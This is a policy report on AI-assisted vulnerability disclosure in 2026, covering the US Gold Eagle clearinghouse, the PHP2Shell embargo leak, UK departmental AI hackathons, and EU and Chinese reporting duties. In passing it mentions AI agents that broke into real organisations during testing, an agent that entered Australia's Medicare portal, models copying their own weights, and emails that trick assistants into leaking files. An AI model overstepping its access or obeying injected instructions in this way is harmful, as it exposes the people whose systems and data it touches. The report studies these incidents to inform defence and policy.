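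Outsiders know even less about the companies. The White House thanked open-source groups and critical infrastructure companies without naming any, and the law firm note Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* says it is still unknown which private companies are involved. A senior official told reporters that the government would use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws (CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). This makes Anthropic a supplier, but doesn't show whether it also sends Gold Eagle the flaws it finds itself. The only outside partner officials named was Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped build the system for receiving reports.

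On launch day, the clearinghouse could receive reports of flaws, but its administrators were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

CISA published a fact sheet on 14 August that was a good deal more modest than the announcement.

| | White House, July 2026 | CISA, August 2026 |
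|---|---|---|
| What Gold Eagle is | "A new operational model for cyber defense" | "A software capability" |
| What it does | Receives and patches flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" | Takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates |
| How it relates to older channels | A "coordinated system" that government and industry built | An addition to CISA's disclosure platform and to private efforts, which all continue |

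CISA's version is easier to believe, because software can sort reports quickly but cannot make a volunteer accept a patch. It also makes Gold Eagle look less new, since the platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), was already CISA's main disclosure tool before the executive order. *Gold Eagle*, an article on the news site The Stack, called the new system "a lot like the old one".

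### From report to patch

Gold Eagle is for reports that arrive in bulk from AI tools. It screens them, and those that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Suppose a bank's security team runs a model over the free image library and gets 30 suspected flaws, including the one that lets a malformed picture crash any program using the library. The team would send these to Gold Eagle. If it had found only that one flaw, by hand, it would report it directly to VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA's guidance to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure.

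The system first looks for duplicates, since another company's model may have found the same flaw with a different picture. Comparing the two files would not reveal this, because all they share is that both trigger the same faulty line of code. A person or program has to trace each crash to its cause. The Software Engineering Institute, which runs the CERT Coordination Center, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach the Center's analysts.

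The next step is validation, which for the image library means opening the picture and seeing whether the program crashes. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated", because companies have become much better at getting models to separate real flaws from nonsense. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, disagrees. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that validation is still largely human work, even at Anthropic. They may be describing different sources of reports, since a company with a good model and a careful team sends few false reports, but a maintainer also receives reports from everyone else.

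The next step is for somebody to rank the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests asking what kind of weakness it is, who can trigger it and from where, and what an attacker could achieve. The picture would score high on the second question, since any website that accepts photographs from strangers is exposed, and lower on the third, since a crash is less serious than an attacker taking control of the server. Another organisation could reasonably rank the flaw differently; a hospital that opens only images from its own scanners can wait longer for a fix than a photo-sharing site. Moussouris makes this point about CISA's own directive on ranking security updates, counting two and possibly three of its four criteria as specific to each organisation.

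The analysts now contact the two volunteers and invite them into the case, where everyone can discuss the flaw privately. CISA lets the finder stay anonymous, although this limits how much they can take part. The parties agree on a publication date, and the volunteers write a patch or approve someone else's. At the launch, the official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would help to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. The government has not published how many engineers there are, who pays them or which projects they help.

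After CISA publishes the flaw in the usual way, users still have to find out that they need the patch. Many commercial products contain open-source code that their makers never documented. When attackers exploited Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, CISA and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop. A clearinghouse might shorten such a search if it knew which products contained the flawed code.

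Most reports will not go through Gold Eagle. Lorenc expects people to use it only when a flaw needs national coordination, and otherwise to tell the vendor or maintainer first. Much therefore depends on whether vendors and maintainers are ready to handle reports. On 15 July, the day after the launch, CISA and the NSA published guidance on this readiness with the British and Dutch cyber security centres and Japan's incident-response centre. It advises suppliers to publish a disclosure policy, accept reports from the public and allow testing of a broad range of products, according to the NSA (2026). A supplier that cannot run such a programme alone can use an intermediary, such as a national incident-response team.

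Moussouris objects that the guidance does not mention the international standard for how a company handles a report internally. She co-wrote that standard, so she has a stake in it, but the omission matters. A company can publish a policy in an afternoon, but it needs a working process to find the responsible engineer, make room in the schedule and ship a tested patch. Without that process, reports pile up.

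### Why sorting reports is not enough

In an example with invented numbers, maintainers receive 1,000 reports a month. Of these, 400 are duplicates and 180 of the rest are wrong, which leaves 420 real flaws. If the maintainers can fix 200 a month, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 220 a month and reaches 2,640 after a year.

Whether a clearinghouse can help depends on how the maintainers spend their time. For example, maintainers with 2,000 hours a month between them might need one hour to check a report and five to fix a flaw. If they receive 1,000 reports in a month and 200 need fixes, checking would take half their time and fixing would take the other half.

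| Arrangement | Hours spent checking | Hours left for fixing | Flaws fixed | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers check every report | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | +220 |
| Clearinghouse removes duplicates and errors | 420 | 1,580 | 316 | +104 |
| Clearinghouse also supplies draft patches that halve the fixing time | 420 | 1,580 | 632 | −212 |

Sorting reports raises the number of fixes by more than half, a large benefit for a service that writes no code, but the backlog still grows. It starts to shrink only when fixing itself gets faster, through draft patches, more engineers or both. The example is also optimistic, because it lets maintainers move their spare hours to wherever the flaws are. In reality, the image library's two volunteers cannot use an hour saved for the maintainers of a database.

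Ranking can help even while the backlog grows. If 42 of the 420 flaws are dangerous and the maintainers fix 200 in no particular order, they will fix about 20 of the dangerous ones. With a reliable ranking, they could fix all 42 in the first week or so. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, probably meant this when he called in August for "ruthless prioritization".

Gold Eagle could itself become the bottleneck. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center cannot afford enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months. If the center could handle only 500 of the 1,000 reports, its queue would grow faster than the maintainers' backlog did.

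The available figures suggest that patching is well behind discovery. In July Moussouris counted 97 patched flaws among nearly 1,600 valid ones on Anthropic's public dashboard, or about 6%. The true share was probably higher, because she found that the dashboard had not been updated since May. Newly reported flaws would also not have had patches yet. Even so, maintainers would have had to fix several hundred more flaws for the share to look healthy. The security company Mandiant reported in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting the flaws.

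Draft patches are the most promising part of the example, because few of the AI-written fixes that Nims of Capital One discussed needed human changes. They work best on isolated mistakes and less well on flaws that come from a program's basic design, as PHP's maintainers found in October.

### Objections to Gold Eagle and the case for it

Defenders of Gold Eagle can argue that a central office could reduce duplicated work. If five banks each pay for a model to search the same software library, four of those searches may find nothing new. Moussouris accepts the point but thinks the benefit would be small, because a clearinghouse can coordinate only its own members, and researchers elsewhere will go on scanning whatever they like. She sees more hope in stopping federal agencies from duplicating each other's searches. Some duplication is also useful, since separate teams can find different flaws,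 as they did in DARPA's contest.

A single list of what to fix first has wider support. The government knows things that a maintainer does not, such as which kinds of equipment a foreign intelligence service has been trying to break into. It can use that knowledge without revealing it, by moving a flaw up the list. Lorenc calls telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks small operators such as town governments would gain most, since they cannot follow all this on their own (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). Volunteers would benefit from experts who help them understand and repair their code. Participants could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions that the maintainers no longer support.

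Companies will contribute to the list only if reporting is safe for them. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief who now works for Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given few details of the protection it would offer. He thinks companies will hesitate most when a flaw has no fix. The White House relies on the 2015 Act for that protection, and the official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

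Moussouris also worries about putting so many unpatched flaws in one place. Instead of breaking into a thousand projects and companies one at a time, a thief could "hit the bug jackpot" by breaking into VINCE. She notes that CISA had left the keys to some of its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that a cyber incident hit the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. Neither case involved VINCE, which the Software Engineering Institute hosts, but both involved agencies that run Gold Eagle. The danger grows with the backlog. In the invented example, a thief who broke in after a year would find more than 2,600 unfixed flaws. Gold Eagle could limit the damage by deleting working demonstrations from its own systems as soon as the maintainer has them.

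The US government might itself use the flaws for spying, since the order gives the NSA a say in a programme that collects unpatched flaws. When the government discovers a flaw itself, it uses an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. According to CISA, the procedure's charter exempts flaws that outsiders report through the agency's disclosure programme, so officials are not supposed to use the procedure to keep the bank's report secret.

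This protection is valuable but has gaps. The charter is older than Gold Eagle, which the order says will also discover flaws. Nobody has explained publicly whether a flaw that government engineers find with Mythos would count as an outside report. The exemption also doesn't clearly stop an intelligence officer who has seen a report from using the flaw in the weeks before a patch comes out. A published rule on who may open a VINCE case, and for what purpose, would settle most of these questions.

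The choice of the Treasury bothers several experts. Moussouris says disclosure depends on trust, which researchers have built over decades with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA but not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the government should restaff CISA instead of starting again. He also thinks the private sector is doing well without any new government body. The Treasury has good relations with banks, but they are mostly users of vulnerable software, and Gold Eagle also has to win over the people who write it.

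Gold Eagle overlaps with three other programmes available to maintainers that summer. The Linux Foundation created Akrites to coordinate disclosure, Chainguard created Athena to organise findings, and IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, which sells fixes. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the programmes will work together and expects a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order. Maintainers with little free time might reasonably want a simpler process.

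Results could settle some of these arguments, but a month after the launch Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear how much value the programme would create, and the government does not appear to have published any figures since. A count of reports received would mean little. Moussouris asked at the start for a baseline of how many flaws organisations fix, how long patches take and how often the same mistakes return. Without measurements from before July 2026, any real improvement will be hard to prove.

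### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October its maintainers published emergency fixes for two critical flaws, at least one of which let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. OpenAI, the research firm Calif and the security company Wiz discovered the flaws, according to Calif's *php2shell*.

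One of the flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nobody knew then how to use it to take over a server. Every repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

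The 2026 discovery made the danger clear. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives most of the dates in this timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The finders' report opens a private case |
| 25 September | A PHP developer proposes a fix |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details and helps to test the fix |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix, which changes 390 files |
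| 20 October | Word leaks, and PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed versions on its own |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP publishes the fixes and the details |

By the end, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). They needed to know because web hosts and makers of operating systems had to prepare their own fixed versions. But as with vetted access to models, each extra participant makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 vendors independently had a 1% chance of leaking, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

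The leak began with an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News. The poster later said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, so someone who did know had presumably been careless. The post came down, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of the finders' demonstration tool also leaked, and the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

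For a day, website owners had rumours but no patch. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the danger was, but that much of the advice was wrong. The setting most people recommended protected against only one of the two flaws, and not the one causing most of the alarm, so owners who relied on it were still exposed. This is a good argument for publishing a short official notice, with a correct workaround, as soon as an embargo starts to fail.

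Chainguard's decision to publish early caused the sharpest quarrel. Lorenc said that other security companies had confirmed real attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. The board member replied that people had only tried to exploit the flaws and nobody had reported succeeding. Barnes sides with PHP because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends whenever someone probes is useless. The other vendors lost their last six hours of preparation. A fixed version can also help attackers, who compare it with the old one to see what changed.

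How Lorenc learned of the flaw supports his position better. On 16 October, a researcher told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, before receiving any details, Chainguard found the same flaw with its own tools, an AI model and a basic prompt. Attackers with a similar model could have found it too, without a leak. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. That was three days before the forum post. The attempt doesn't prove that anyone had succeeded, and Chainguard's six hours still weren't worth it. But eight-week embargoes will be harder to justify if a model can rediscover the flaw in one night.

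Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. InfoQ reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. At first few successful attacks appeared, and some people suspected that the warnings had been exaggerated. On 27 October, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that attackers had succeeded. A day later, Corvin (2026) described in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* attacks in four countries that had compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. All these reports came after the patch was available to everyone.

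PHP's maintainers handled a third flaw more calmly. They left the fix for a routine release because the flaw required what the PHP Foundation called "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Ranking flaws is most useful for decisions like this, and the maintainers made this one without a national list, a few days after dealing with an emergency.

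It is not publicly known whether Gold Eagle had any part in the case. Barnes and Daubois name researchers, vendors and maintainers in their accounts, but not the clearinghouse. CISA issued an alert on the day of the release, but it would have done so before Gold Eagle existed.

A working clearinghouse might have helped most in 2024, when the maintainers lacked proof that the flaw was dangerous. Engineers who supplied that proof could have moved the flaw to the top of the list two years earlier. Choosing between several bad repairs would have been just as hard, though, and by October 2026 the engineers would have been one more group trusted to keep the flaw secret. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*).

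## Programmes in the United Kingdom and other countries, 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2026, while the United States was setting up a clearinghouse for flaws in everyone's software, the British government was using similar AI models to search its own code. The European Union and China have gone further than either country in one respect by requiring companies to report certain flaws to the authorities.

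### The NCSC, UK AISI and the Laboratory for AI Security Research

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations, helps victims of serious attacks and coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. UK AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. Roughly, UK AISI works out what a model can do and the NCSC tells organisations how to respond. In August 2026, for example, the NCSC advised organisations that use AI agents to limit the agents' access and keep a way to shut them down in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

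The division isn't strict. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI also spent two weeks using models to look for badly chosen settings in its own cloud systems. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so people who report flaws to it have the same worry as people who report to a programme involving the NSA. In 2018, GCHQ published an outline of how it decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Its default is to disclose, but outsiders cannot check individual decisions.

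The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) carries out longer-term research. The government launched this partnership at a NATO conference in London in November 2024. According to TechRound, its government funding is £8.22 million, about a third of what DARPA set aside for prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge. The partners outside government are the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, a London innovation company (Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*).

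LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes a different role for each partner. The Turing Institute does research for national security, and the Belfast team works with companies to develop and demonstrate AI-based security technology. Plexal brings in start-ups, investors and large companies. Oxford trains doctoral students and studies weaknesses in AI supply chains. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* describes the government's money as a first investment that should attract more from industry.

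The large AI developers are not among the partners LASR lists, so LASR is a weaker link between researchers and developers than UK AISI's testing. Its most visible work is helping small companies. According to LASR, Pytilia, a company in its Validate programme, is working on the false alarms that overload security analysts. Another group of start-ups is working on AI supply chains (Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*). LASR does not appear to have published any measure of whether these products make their users safer. Two years is a short time for research, but some of the companies sell tools that customers could already be testing.

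### The government hackathons

The government has published much more about its own use of AI. In the first half of 2026, teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to look for flaws in publicly available government code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran the sessions with specialists from UK AISI. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* doesn't name the nine organisations or list the AI models they used. One department wrote reusable instructions for Claude, so at least one team probably used an Anthropic model.

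Public code was a practical starting point because departments had reviewed it before publication and could send it to an AI company with little further checking. Attackers can also read this code, and some of them have the same models.

The organisers let each team build its own method. One team passed the code through six AI agents in turn, each reading and challenging the previous agent's work. For example, one agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding a backup mechanism. After the agents finished, a team member checked the results line by line and removed false alarms.

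Another team ran ordinary scanning software first and gave its warnings to a model as leads. More models then looked for ways an attacker could combine several small flaws into one attack, and assessed whether each finding was realistic. A third team turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of instructions, so that different people would search the same way.

The teams reported 407 findings. One of the critical ones affected an automated process behind an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment, and the process would run part of it as a program, possibly exposing secret keys. Unlike the CV trick, this weakness could be fixed with ordinary programming.

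The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that the departments fixed every critical vulnerability and found no sign that attackers had used any of the 407. It does not say how many of the rest the departments fixed, though other safeguards already limited the risk from some of them. Muncaster (2026) writes in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", but the centre does not report that hundreds were patched.

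The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. DARPA's finalists spent far more per flaw, but they had to prove or patch each one, whereas a hackathon finding only had to pass a team's checks. The £13,000 excludes the wages of the people who did the checking, which were probably the larger cost. The centre concluded that agents produce possible flaws far faster than people can confirm them, and that a careless search just moves the work to security teams that are already overworked.

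Even so, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that models inside government were finding flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*).

The centre also concluded from the teams' work that many leading models, and some slightly behind them, scan code about equally well if people design the process carefully. This soon became important, because on 12 June the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Muncaster wrote that the effect on the British programme was unclear, but if the finding holds, a department that loses one model can continue with another. UK AISI has no such substitute, because it needs access to a model to test it.

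By October the government had run two pilots, which presumably included the hackathons. Eighteen departments took part. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written statement to Parliament that departments had used AI "to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities" in 548 collections of code (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), calls these vulnerabilities "potential", so the total may include some that needed no repair.

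A more useful figure is the time taken to fix known weaknesses, which Narayan said the government's central monitoring service had helped to cut from 50 days to eight (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Moussouris had wanted measurements like this for Gold Eagle. The improvement came before the wider use of AI scanning, so it is mainly evidence that it helps to tell departments promptly about their flaws and check that they fix them. It also gives the government a baseline for judging the AI programme.

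### The plans of October 2026

Narayan's statement of 12 October followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations while being tested. Few of the plans in the statement were ready to take effect.

| Plan | State at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use AI to search more government systems for flaws | Announced as an urgent extension of the pilots; needs no new law |
| Test the newest models at UK AISI | Under way |
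| Respond to serious incidents caused by AI agents | Officials are still working out how |
| Cover AI incidents and near misses in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament; not in force |
| Develop ways to verify developers' claims about their models | The government has promised to explore the idea |

The testing had been in doubt because, according to Muncaster, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the most powerful models. Narayan told Parliament that British officials had negotiated with the developers and the US government to keep UK AISI's pre-release access to models, and that UK AISI was now testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

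The NCSC, UK AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are preparing a plan for incidents involving AI agents. It should let the government quickly establish what went wrong, contain the damage and help those affected. The plan could go further than the American playbook by having officials ask the developer for the agent's logs and a list of the systems it entered, but the government has not published any such details.

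The most important legal change is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in 2025. Rules from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious disruptions within 72 hours. The Bill would require a first report to the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. It would also cover more technology suppliers, which would have to notify affected customers (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

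On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The amendment left the details to later regulations and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government also proposed that information be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would reassure companies that fear their reports will be shared too widely, but it would exclude Japan, whose incident-response centre had written guidance on disclosure with the NCSC three months earlier.

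Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the Bill's new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee thought the Bill too weak and wanted it to cover more organisations. Both criticisms could be right, since a law can give ministers wide powers over a few AI developers and still not cover many ordinary companies.

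The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter still described the legislation as a bill four days later. Companies will have time to prepare even after it passes, because enforcement is not expected until 2028, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

Ministers also announced on 3 December that they would ban some ransom payments and require reports of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. These measures need a separate bill, which the government has not yet published.

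The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no special defence for security research. KBY Technologies describes a proposal, reported in May 2026, that would protect researchers who scan internet-connected systems and stop as soon as they find a flaw. Only British nationals accredited by a professional body would qualify. This is much narrower than the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want. It would not protect an amateur who tests a chatbot, and Cathedral's agents would clearly have exceeded its limits.

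### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU has fewer partnerships of this kind and relies more on legislation. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, mostly coordinates. It runs a public database of software flaws, assigns CVE numbers and supports the national incident-response teams, which deal directly with companies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the largest AI models.

The AI Act adds security duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading models pass. The provider must adequately protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

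The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A provider that follows the code sends a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, including theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The code also counts it as a security breach if a model copies its own weights outside the developer's control. The code therefore covers some of the incidents that fall between security and safety in the American playbook.

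The Cyber Resilience Act applies to far more companies because it covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Most of its requirements start in December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026, according to a security consultant quoted in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026).

A maker must report a flaw when it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw on someone's system without permission. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Reports go through an ENISA-run platform that sends them to ENISA and the responsible national team at the same time. The maker must also tell affected users. A similar timetable applies to severe incidents that affect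 a product's security.

The definition would not have settled the dispute over whether attackers had exploited PHP's flaws or only tried to. An unsuccessful attempt probably would not require a report, so a company would have had 24 hours to decide the same question. The Act does not cover volunteers who write free software without any commercial purpose, but it does cover companies that build that software into products they sell.

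The timetable fits model flaws less well. If attackers hide instructions in emails that make an AI assistant leak files, its maker can send the first two reports on time. But it is hard to know when the 14 days begin if nobody can fix the weakness completely. The maker could count a new filter as the workaround, although attackers may still get past it. The duty may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website, since the Act covers online services mainly where a product depends on them.

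Other EU laws can apply to the same incident. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists five that may affect AI agents, depending on what an agent does and who uses it. If an email tricked a German hospital's AI assistant into forwarding patients' records, the hospital would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and might have only 24 to warn the national cybersecurity authority. The supplier might have to report an exploited flaw to ENISA and the national team. If the leak counted as a serious incident, the developer of the underlying model would also have to report it to the AI Office. Each recipient has a different reason to know, but writing reports would take the hospital's staff away from closing the leak.

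### What a duty does to voluntary sharing

A duty to report can make silence unprofitable. In the example of the ten AI developers, each gained $300,000 by staying silent while the others shared. If a silent developer risked a fine of $15 million, close to the fixed maximum of €15 million under the Cyber Resilience Act, the expected fine would exceed that gain once the chance of being caught rose above 2%. Legal protection and a trusted convener, which reduce the gain to $50,000, would lower that threshold to about 0.3%.

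But the duty is to report to an authority, so the other nine developers learn nothing unless the authority passes the report on. The EU's national teams normally send reports to one another, though they can delay this for security reasons, and they do not have to tell the maker's competitors. A company that has met its legal duty may feel it has done enough, and its lawyers may advise it to leave out anything the law doesn't require. Engineers who used to phone a colleague at another company could need approval for every message.

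A reporting duty also puts companies that detect problems at a disadvantage, because the deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the problem. A company that keeps poor logs has less to report. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory reporting will achieve little unless companies watch what their agents are doing. She cited an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light. The problem is worse for the British plan to collect near misses, since a near miss has no victim and often nobody outside the company knows about it. If regulators fined companies for the near misses they reported, companies would soon report fewer of them.

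Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, and anyone may voluntarily report other flaws, threats or near misses without taking on extra duties. But regulators can still punish the poor security that a report reveals. In the United States, by contrast, regulators may not use indicators shared under the 2015 Act to bring enforcement actions.

A narrow duty to report probably does little harm to voluntary sharing. The EU requires reports only about severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already using, so companies remain free to exchange everything else. The duty also gives the authorities a minimum of information that does not depend on companies' willingness to share. The American automated feed had no such minimum when its largest contributor left. The EU duty is less than three months old, so there is no good evidence yet of its effects.

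### China's 48-hour rule

China has had a much broader duty since September 2021. Companies that make software or network equipment must report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Nobody may publish details before a fix is available unless the maker and the ministry agree. The rule also forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found the flaw in the free image library could therefore tell its two volunteers, but not the CERT Coordination Center, which might help them.

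Under the EU's duty, a European authority learns of flaws that at least one attacker already has. The Chinese ministry can receive reports of flaws that nobody else knows about, while almost every user is still exposed, and these are the flaws most useful to a spy.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national incident-response centre. The centre's partners include bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, so spies could learn of the flaws this way. Microsoft had gone further in its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, arguing that the rule's first full year probably helped to explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but Chinese hackers were also improving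 in other ways, and neither study linked a particular reported flaw to a particular attack.

The evidence that the rule affects companies is clearer. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw in Log4j and reported it to the maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry complained that the company had not promptly told it too, and suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Other Chinese companies could see that reporting a flaw only to the people who can fix it was risky.

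A broad duty to report flaws can help defenders, because a ministry that knows about every flaw can warn power stations and hospitals early, and no company can hide a problem to protect its reputation. But researchers abroad have less reason to report a flaw to a company that must pass it to a government they distrust. AI makes the issue more serious, because a company that used to find ten flaws a year in its own products may now find hundreds, and the ministry would learn of them all before most users have a patch.

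Security specialists raised a milder version of this objection in Europe. They warned in a 2023 open letter that the Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government bodies early knowledge of unpatched flaws, which officials could misuse or thieves could steal. The power to delay passing on a report partly addresses this concern. The EU also has no general ban on its members' intelligence agencies using what makers report.

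### Voluntary, contractual and compulsory sharing

Contracts are a middle option between voluntary reporting and a legal duty to report. An ISAC or a vetted-access programme can require its members to report and expel those who don't. It can also change its rules quickly, but it cannot bind companies that never join.

| Arrangement | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Protection for the reporter |
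|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary: the 2015 Act in the United States | Nobody | CISA, an ISAC or another company | No deadline | Shield from lawsuits while the Act is in force |
| Contractual: membership or access terms | Those who agreed to report | The other members or the organiser | As agreed | Promises that bind only those who made them |
| Compulsory: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, if attackers are using a flaw or a severe incident occurs | National team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 | Reporting alone adds no liability |
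| Compulsory: EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful models, after a serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials must keep secrets confidential |
| Compulsory: UK Bill, not in force | Essential services and some technology suppliers | Regulator and NCSC | 24 hours, then 72 | Limits on which countries may receive the information |
| Compulsory: China's 2021 rule | Makers of software and network equipment, for any flaw in their products | Industry ministry | 48 hours | No comparable shield |

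A company that sells in several of these places has to follow the rules of each. An American company that sells software in Europe has 24 hours to tell ENISA if attackers are using a flaw in that software, while telling CISA is voluntary under the 2015 Act.

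## The White House task force, the company accord and the cryptography findings, autumn 2026

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after the European duty to report exploited flaws took effect. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both made the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

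### What the six companies promised

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration early in December. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each commitment might help anyone outside the company.

| Deadline | Commitment | Possible benefit to others |
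|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agencies and other developers know whom to call |
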